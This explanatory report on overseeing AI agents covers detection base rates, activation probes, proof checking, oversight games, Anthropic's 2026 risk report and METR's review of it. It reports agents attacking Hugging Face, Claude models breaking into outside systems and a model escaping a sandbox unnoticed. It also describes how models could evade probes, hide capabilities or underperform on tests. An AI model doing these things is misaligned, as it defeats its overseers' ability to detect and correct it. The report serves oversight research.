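Even an accurate detector can be nearly useless by itself when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company has a million agent runs, of which 10 are bad, and a probe catches 95 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. The probe will catch 9 or 10 of the bad runs and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 will be real.

The general rule is

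odds after an alarm = odds before × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds that a run is bad start at 10 to 999,990, or about 1 to 100,000. An alarm from this probe multiplies them by 95, which is a lot of evidence but still leaves them at about 1 to 1,050. A second check with the same accuracy and independent errors multiplies them by 95 again:

| Independent checks that flag the run | Bad runs remaining | Good runs remaining |
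|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.0 | 100 |
| Three | 8.6 | 1 |

If a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm, one check creates almost 1,700 hours of work, while two create about 18 hours. But two checks miss an average of 0.5 more bad runs than one.

The checks must make different mistakes for this to work. A second probe trained on the same examples might repeat half of the first one's false alarms, which would leave 5,000 good runs flagged instead of 100. A natural language autoencoder reads the activations differently but could be wrong about the same ones. A monitor that reads the agent's actions is probably more independent, though an agent doing legitimate security testing might well set off both the monitor and the probe.

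The 1 percent false alarm rate must also apply to a whole run. A probe gives a score at every token, and if each token had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, nearly every good run of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one. Companies therefore have to combine the scores over a run and set the threshold on complete runs. The 95 percent catch rate is harder to check, because a company with 10 bad runs in a million has few real examples and has to use staged ones.

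### Could activations be better evidence than text?

The optimistic case is that an agent computes with its activations, so a plan it leaves out of its notes still has to be somewhere in them. Henry argues that a model that behaves well only when watched can pass a test, but would not obviously fool someone reading what it computes. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model, but it might still describe a dishonest model honestly, because its reward depends on rebuilding the activation and not on making the model look good.

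A model's plan may not stay in a form these tools can detect. If training penalises a model when a tool detects a behaviour in its activations, the model can learn to keep the behaviour but change its activations so that the tool misses it.

Probes also need very little compute. For a vector of 8,192 numbers, a probe needs 8,192 multiplications per token, while a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 100 billion to process that token. The probe adds less than a ten-millionth to the compute, so a company could scan every token of every run. Natural language autoencoders need far more compute because they write about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply them to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

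A probe could select which runs to describe. If it flagged about 10,000 of the million runs, describing 50 activations from each would take 250 million tokens, compared with 25 billion for all the runs. Describing the activation at every token would again produce too much to read. At the illustrative total of 2.6 billion tokens for the Hugging Face transcripts, the descriptions would come to 1.3 trillion tokens.

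UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) nonetheless concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. OpenAI likewise accepts that monitors could use activations but says it has so far relied on the chain of thought as well. The latent-reasoning studies support this caution, since their successes involve short calculations in models that learned from written solutions. A more convincing test would take a capable model that had learned to reason in vectors without such solutions and give it an aim known only to the testers. Investigators would have to find that aim, and also report finding none in an otherwise identical model without one.

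## Checking work that exceeds the checker's ability

People can sometimes check work without understanding the reasoning that produced it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was far too long for anyone to read, but other mathematicians and programmers certified it as correct the next day.

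The Hugging Face attack was easier to investigate partly because the agents were not generally much more capable than people. Overseers could do without that condition if they could reliably check work beyond their own ability. In mathematics they can, as with this proof, because they can say exactly what they are checking for. Results on less exact tasks are much less encouraging.

### How a small program checks a huge proof

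The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The claimed proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take almost 24 years of full-time work.

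*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, a rule permits the step "12 is even" after "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4". A program can check each step mechanically without knowing what the proof is about, even if the step was extremely hard to find and the idea behind it is deep.

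In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each proof. People and AI models can use any method to find the steps, because the kernel should reject a step that doesn't follow. Overseers therefore have to trust the kernel rather than Claude.

The certificate, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), rests on four findings:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it carefully.
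2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge proved with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They read only an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

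In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports a separate check run on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which it accepts without proof. A second, independently written kernel checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors.

The kernel could have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, since different programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. There are now 36 checkers, but they could all share a flaw in Lean's logic. Breitner's own checker,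 con-leche, addresses this with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a false result.

AI has also made formal proofs much faster to write. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's agents wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Whoever produces a result can now do most of the work of making it checkable, and an overseer can reject any result that comes without a proof.

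Checking still takes resources. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes running out of memory while compiling the Fermat proof and finishing only when Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An overseer who borrows a computer from the company under review gives up some independence, though the Riemann proof had enough outside checkers to avoid this problem.

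None of this explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22, but it still derived the proof's central inequality from thirteen unproved hypotheses. Three days later, a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared. A person could read it in about five working weeks at ten seconds a line. Mathematicians can accept the result while they study the reasons for it, but overseers often need to know why an agent did something before they can decide how to respond.

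### Stating the goal beforehand

A proof checker checks a proof only against the statement someone has written. Xena gives an example in which two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. But the whole numbers in Lean include zero, and setting a, b and c to zero makes the two sides equal, so the statement as written is false.

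That mistake would do little harm, because no valid proof of a false statement exists. A misstatement that makes the goal easier is more dangerous, because the proof may be valid but establish less than readers think. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. About 290 of its results came with Lean code, and for around 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

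For some theorems, even the statement is hard to check. The Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 crucial lines that an AI wrote, and Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because people had agreed on the formal statement before the proof existed.

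Overseers of agents can state some goals just as exactly. They can define what it means for a program to sort a list, or forbid an agent to send data outside the company. Many of their other questions have no such definition:

| Question about an agent | Could people state the test exactly beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Does its program sort every list correctly? | Yes, and a formal proof could cover every possible list |
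| Did it change files outside its folder? | Yes, but the answer is only as good as the log |
| Does its report omit anything important? | Only in part, since what matters may emerge later |
| Did it mean to deceive its user? | No, because the same act can be a mistake or a deception |
| Would it behave as well with wider access? | No, because nobody can list every situation it might meet |

An exact goal may also leave out what people care about. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, agents could produce the correct flag without using the intended flaw. How a proof was found does not affect whether it is valid, but when an agent works in the real world, overseers usually care about its method as much as the result.

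### Overseeing stronger models in steps

Where no exact test exists, overseers have to compare the agent's skill with their own. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* does this with games between a "Guard", which tries to catch misconduct, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. Engels and his co-authors rate both on the Elo scale from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

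p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Suppose the Guard is rated 1,000 and the Houdini 1,200. The difference divided by 400 is 0.5, and 10 to the power of 0.5 is about 3.16, so the Guard wins 1 / (1 + 3.16), or about 24 percent, of games.

Unlike chess ratings, the paper's ratings separate general ability from skill at a particular game. A model's general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, and the model gets separate game ratings for playing as Guard and as Houdini. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game at all, and above a higher level, extra ability makes no difference. Between those levels, the game rating rises in a straight line with general ability, and the line may be steep or shallow. A 400-point lead in general rating may therefore produce a much larger or smaller lead in the game. If Houdini's 400-point general lead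 produced only a 100-point lead in the game, the Guard would win 36 percent of the time instead of 9 percent.

The four games behaved very differently:

| Game | Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success against a Houdini 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | Helped both, but Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helped judges, not debaters | 51.7% |
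| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Helped both, but Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helped Guards, with little effect on Houdinis | 9.4% |

In Debate, the judge gained almost nothing from the arguments, because a success rate of 51.7 percent is barely better than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. The other three games had lower success rates, but these are not directly comparable because a random player would almost never win.

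The result for hidden malfunctions is also ambiguous. Stronger Houdinis did better mainly because more of their malfunctions worked. The Guards were no more likely to miss a working malfunction when a stronger model had made it. UK AISI's sandbox tests have the same ambiguity.

The success rates in the table already reflect the best number of steps in a chain of oversight, where each model that passes becomes the Guard for a slightly stronger one. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

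Suppose the target has a general lead of 400 points, game skill rises one point for each point of general ability, and Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability. Overseeing the target directly succeeds 50 percent of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76 percent of the time, which gives 58 percent overall. Three steps give 56 percent and four give 52, because each additional step is another chance to fail. Steps help only when the game favours the overseer to begin with. Without the Guards' advantage, direct oversight would succeed 9 percent of the time and two steps 6 percent.

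The multiplication assumes that each step's result does not affect the others. A model that fooled its Guard at the first step could help the next model cheat, but the experiments did not test this. They simulated single steps and calculated the rest from fitted lines. The models were also told to misbehave rather than trained to, and the malfunctions were often obvious to people. The exact percentages, from models of early 2025, are therefore a poor guide to current systems. The finding that results depend on how the task is set up is more likely to still hold.

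Even a good success rate may not be enough if companies have to repeat the process for each generation of models. If the chance of failure is q each time, and any failure means losing control permanently, the chance of still having control after k generations is (1 − q)^k. With a 10 percent failure rate and two generations a year, the chance of still having control falls to one half in a little over three years. With a 1 percent failure rate, that takes about 34 years.

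### Finding mistakes in difficult physics

Overseers who read an agent's reasoning must be able to tell when it goes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hard physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a multidisciplinary benchmark. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error along the way.

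Eight AI monitors then read the solutions without knowing the correct answers. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions a monitor flags and the share of sound ones it clears. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The monitors averaged 63.7 percent, and the best, Claude Fable 5, reached 84.4. It caught 73 percent of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones. On average, the monitors identified the exact step of the first error in only 26 percent of flawed solutions.

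Fable 5 scored respectably, but it is a stronger model than the Claude that wrote a third of the solutions. Overseers will often have to check work by models more capable than they are.

People also found the task difficult. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent on which step contained the first error. The researchers also concluded that 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely had incorrect or physically defective reference answers. As work approaches the limit of what experts can judge, the labels researchers use to score monitors become unreliable too.

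Telling the monitors the correct answer raised their average score to 79.6 percent, mostly because they could compare it with the solution's final answer. The share of errors they caught rose by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong, but there was no evidence of improvement when it was right. A rule that compared only final answers would have scored 88.8 percent while missing every flawed argument with a correct conclusion.

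The researchers confirmed this by telling seven monitors that the wrong answers in a set of solutions were correct. The rate at which monitors flagged these solutions was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In more than half of the 177 cases where a monitor had already found the exact error on its own, it now judged the solution free of errors. Stronger monitors were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83 percent of these solutions when it had no answer, but 19 percent when it was told the wrong answer was correct.

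The researchers also tested false answers that contradicted sound solutions. These answers raised the share of sound solutions that the monitors flagged by 58 percentage points. In 83 percent of the newly flagged solutions, the monitors blamed a particular step in the middle of the reasoning, so someone reading the report would see a specific error attributed to a correct step.

An overseer could make a similar mistake when an agent's work has passed its tests, since the result may make a monitor less critical of how the agent got there. It would help to have the monitor judge the reasoning before it sees the test results, and to keep that verdict on record. Letting it revise the verdict afterwards is riskier, because once the monitors learned that a solution's final answer was correct, they withdrew some valid objections along with the mistaken ones.

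The study does not show how well monitors detect sabotage. The errors were honest mistakes, and only two of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers had a serious gap in the main argument. An agent trying to mislead a monitor might leave clearer signs of its purpose, or it might choose errors that the monitor is likely to miss.

### When models make the same mistakes

Different Lean checkers add assurance because they are unlikely to fail in the same place. AI reviewers offer less of this protection. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers adjusted for this:

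similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In a simplified case that counts only whether answers are right or wrong, two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 810 questions and both wrong on 10, so the expected agreement is 82 percent. If they are instead both wrong on 60, they are both right on 860, and the observed agreement is 92 percent. The similarity is the agreement above the expected level (0.10) divided by the most it could have been (0.18), or about 0.56. A reviewer that shares 60 of the other model's 100 mistakes can be expected to catch at most 40 of them, compared with 90 if the mistakes were unrelated. The full measure also accounts for whether two wrong answers are the same and how confident the models are.

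Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. This could explain part of the sympathy that analysis agents showed in the Hugging Face inquiry. When a weaker model was used to train a stronger one, the stronger model gained more if the two had different knowledge. An overseer may therefore do better with a slightly weaker reviewer from a different family than with a close copy of the agent.

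Using another company's model would not remove every shared weakness. The seven monitors that received false answers in the physics study came from several developers, yet all seven moved in the same direction on every comparison, so a majority vote among them would have corrected few of their mistakes. The remedy was to withhold the false answer from all of them.

### How fast agents are improving

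METR measures an agent's time horizon in hours of skilled human work. In its tests, agents may write out their reasoning and use tools, unlike in UK AISI's no-CoT tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, which is about a tenfold increase a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued for another year, the figure would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

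Measuring such horizons takes a lot of human work because people have to do the tasks for comparison. If 100 tasks took 270 hours each and three people attempted every one, the comparison would require about 40 years of full-time work, and the models being assessed would be obsolete before it was finished.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a plausible systematic error in those human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The people who attempted the harder tasks may also have been more skilled,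 which could affect the growth rate, and the analysis could not test this.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for mathematics without written reasoning, Astra's increase from about 6 to 40 minutes was a smaller advance than the ratio suggests.

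Agents are improving more slowly, or from a lower starting point, at work without a clear test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

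Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google with figures extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap with OpenAI stayed constant and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, OpenAI's real work would trail the extrapolation by about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

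The near-human condition therefore still holds for much ordinary work, though it has failed in parts of mathematics. This only partly helps oversight, because AI reviewers also lack good judgement. Agents could become much better at producing work before reviewers become good at assessing why the agents did it.

### Failures without a plan

More capable agents may also fail in less organised ways. *The Hot Mess of AI* divides a model's errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Its measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For numerical answers, this is

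incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half averages 10, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

For every task and leading model in the study, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the task, but larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings. The paper predicts that future AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, but will less often pursue a wrong goal consistently.

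An overseer can catch random errors more easily than consistent ones by running an agent several times. If an agent makes independent mistakes in 20 percent of its runs, a majority of five runs will be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. If it fails on the same 20 percent of tasks in every run, repetition doesn't help. The overseer also has to compare the runs before any of them takes effect, because a single bad run could delete a database before the overseer checks it against the others.

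Incoherent failures are harder to explain. Investigators may search for a motive that never existed, or find a different reason in each transcript. Tests before release are also less informative, because an agent that behaved well ten times may behave differently on the eleventh. But an agent that cannot keep to a plan will struggle to maintain a deception for days.

Consistent failures can increase even as incoherence makes up a larger share of the error. If the total error grows from 10 to 40 units as tasks get longer, and the incoherent share rises from 50 to 70 percent, the consistent part still grows from 5 units to 12. Agents can also compensate for one another, as they did on the message board in the Hugging Face attack. A coordinator that keeps useful suggestions and ignores stray ones could make the group more consistent than any of its members.

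## Anthropic's claim of low risk and METR's review of it

AI companies have to decide whether their agents are safe enough to use long before anyone knows how well people will oversee later ones. Anthropic gave its reasons in its *Risk Report* of August 14, 2026, which covers its models up to July 15 and rates the risk of catastrophe from their misalignment as low. Misalignment here covers anything a model computes that could influence its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

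*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic again chose "very low" in February 2026, then raised its risk rating in August, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Three verbal ratings are weak evidence of a trend, and the August change partly reflects Anthropic's doubts about its own evidence.

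### How Anthropic reached its rating

Anthropic considered known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model in a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. As Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it broke each of these down in the same way:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

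Most of Anthropic's argument depends on its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". In tests, the models were bad at reasoning opaquely, at leaving things out of their chains of thought and at disguising their actions. If they can't do these things well, Anthropic's other evidence is stronger, because a misaligned model would probably have revealed its misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

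Anthropic considered severe, widespread misalignment very unlikely, citing its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained these ones, and its tests of their behaviour. It was less confident about misalignment limited to particular contexts. Mowshowitz finds that part of the case weak and points out that a model could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Repeating ordinary tests would not reveal this kind of misalignment.

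Anthropic also argued that its safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. Its main reason, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, is that a model would have to think a great deal about a harmful plan before succeeding even once, and monitors would catch it at least once. If a monitor had an independent 10 percent chance of catching each of 30 attempts, it would catch at least one about 96 percent of the time. But if the attempts share a feature that the monitor can't detect, it may miss all 30.

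Together, these claims implied a very low risk. Anthropic rated the risk "low" instead because it had become less certain of the claims. It also had Claude review the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude shared his concern that Anthropic knows in advance which measures it will use to judge a model, so its training may improve the results on those measures without improving the model.

### What Anthropic's searches found

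Much of this case depends on the assumption that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour in its records. Anthropic relies on AI for most of this checking, including automated monitoring of transcripts after the agents have acted. Events that summer showed how such checks can fail.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The test instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but the tests had been misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search, which the company had delegated to AI agents, missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff collecting material for METR came across these transcripts and found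 a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched far more widely, in two layers:

1. An initial scan looked through about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses.
2. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged, or about 1.9 percent.

This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is some reassurance, but four known cases are too few to show reliably what share of incidents the search catches. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, and one that caught 80 percent would do so about 41 percent of the time. The search also looked only for signs of internet access. If an agent had sabotaged an experiment on Anthropic's computers, its transcript could have been among the 472 million that Claude never reviewed.

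The transcripts were still open to interpretation after they were found. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies. According to Calvin, Anthropic sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, saying that the misconfiguration explained such incidents better than misaligned goals did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

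Another gap, unrelated to agents, was that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company had not noticed this earlier. A disabled filter raises no alarms, so a company that judges its safeguards by the number of alarms can mistake a gap for good behaviour.

### Why METR agreed but was not reassured

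Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

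Limited capability is only a temporary reason to consider the risk low. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is inclined to cause a catastrophe, a 1 percent chance that it is able to, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. If these are independent, the risk is 0.05 percent. If a later model has a 50 percent chance of being able to, the risk rises to 2.5 percent, fifty times as high, even though the other two probabilities haven't changed.

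Capabilities were changing while METR worked on its review. METR has measured time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a rate at which they would have nearly doubled between July 15 and October 20. A developer can repeat its capability tests on each new model, so it could in principle renew the argument many times. But each renewal requires the new model to fail the tests without deliberately underperforming. The ability to act covertly is especially hard to rule out, since a model that has it may be able to hide it from the tests. Later results also weaken Anthropic's claim, notably UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed from a weak sandbox far more often than earlier models.

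METR's doubt about the methods matters more for the future. Good results from a safety assessment are informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced worse ones. Suppose an overseer initially sees a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and harmless models pass the assessment 95 percent of the time. A pass lowers that estimate only to about 4 percent if dangerous models would pass 80 percent of the time, but to about half a percent if they would pass 10 percent of the time.

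A monitor can also accept a model's excuses too readily, such as that it mistakenly believed its targets were simulated. Davies and Bearman cite METR's review and Anthropic's incident assessment for this danger.

METR saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, including examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR relied on that document alone, without checking the underlying records, and describes its review as relatively lightweight.

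Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. In response to Anthropic's feedback before publication, METR clarified some wording and improved a method, but did not change its conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low (METR, 2026). It agreed, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since February. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Insufficient reasoning does no harm while the risk is in fact low, but the same reasoning could lead Anthropic to call the risk low after it has risen.

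### More access for METR, but not for readers

Anthropic has since let outsiders see much more. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, though it can remove confidential information.

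The first results came out on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had changed the wording of that threshold since its previous report, which makes the two versions harder to compare.

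METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the public a valuable second opinion from people with good access, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind its conclusions. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. It added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it.

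Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders cannot yet properly audit such claims. Companies do not make standardised claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment benchmark results, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

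### Monitoring more of what agents do

The share of activity that monitors cover is easier to measure, and it can grow quickly. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's current monitoring system was not running on the test they were taking. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

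Anthropic made similar changes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them, and some stayed paused after most training had resumed. It designed the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

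These changes support the argument that AI review can grow along with the agents' work, since two companies greatly extended their monitoring within months. But coverage is only part of what determines how much misconduct a company detects:

share detected = share of activity monitored × share of monitored misconduct that the monitor catches

Rapid growth in monitoring coverage can temporarily hide a decline in monitorability. Suppose a company monitors half of its agents' activity and catches 90 percent of the misconduct there, or 45 percent overall. If it then monitors everything, but its agents become harder to read and it catches only 60 percent of misconduct, overall detection still rises. If the catch rate falls to 40 percent with the next generation of agents, overall detection falls to 40 percent too, and the company can't offset the drop by expanding coverage.

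### A proposal for standard disclosures

In November 2026, Davies and Bearman proposed that developers publish five kinds of information about written reasoning with each major model. They started with 21 candidates and scored each on how informative, practical and easy for outsiders to verify it was. Unlike a limit on perplexity, publishing this information would not restrict what developers build.

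| Disclosure | What a developer would provide | What outsiders could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw chains of thought and architectural details for qualified third parties | Whether models still need written reasoning for complex work |
| Naturalness | Average readability, from 0 for unintelligible to 4 for easy to follow | Whether reasoning is drifting away from ordinary language |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests, before and after the training that follows pretraining | Whether the text reflects the model's computation, and whether training made it less faithful |
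| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor | How often different monitors miss the same kinds of harm |
| Uplift | Detection from actions alone, reasoning alone, and everything together | How much written reasoning adds to what actions reveal |

Reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways, so testing its faithfulness takes several methods. A tester can add hints to the question, alter the reasoning, or reword it without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops after the rewording, the original wording may have carried information that readers could not see.

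Much of this already exists. Google DeepMind reports readability in almost the proposed form, and all three developers that Davies and Bearman audited compare monitors with and without access to the reasoning. But the developers' tasks, conditions and scores differ. If one developer reports that 5 percent of harmful acts go undetected and another reports 10 percent, the first developer may have a better monitor or an easier test.

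The proposal would only partly solve this. Davies and Bearman want a shared set of threats but would let developers choose their own evaluations, so that they can adopt better methods and have less opportunity to game a fixed test. This would make it harder to track changes over time. A developer that replaces its test should therefore run the old and new versions on at least one model, to show how much of any change in the score comes from the test itself.

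Uplift can also shrink for good or bad reasons. If a monitor catches 70 percent of harmful acts from actions alone and 85 percent with the reasoning, the uplift is 15 points. It could fall to 5 because monitors have become better at judging actions, or because the reasoning has become less informative. Publishing all the scores would let readers tell which had happened.

Davies and Bearman also hope that disclosure would put reputational pressure on developers to preserve monitorability, and would assure each company that its competitors were preserving it too. OpenAI's experience gives limited support for this. It reported that Astra's monitorability had declined, attracted a good deal of criticism, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. Their proposal also leaves out the share of activity that monitors cover.

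### Measurements that would reveal a trend

Repeating a test with planted misbehaviour on each generation of models is the most direct way to see whether oversight is keeping pace, because the testers know what the monitor should find. They need about 430 planted cases per generation to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 95 to 90 percent, at the usual standard of statistical significance. Such a fall would double the number of misses. The cases also have to become more difficult as agents improve, or the monitor's score may rise only because the cases are outdated.

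How much the ability to reason without writing matters depends on what harmful plans require. If agents' ability to do long tasks grew faster with written reasoning than without it, a growing share of their work would still depend on text. That would help overseers less if a dangerous plan needed only an hour of unwritten reasoning and agents could already do that much.
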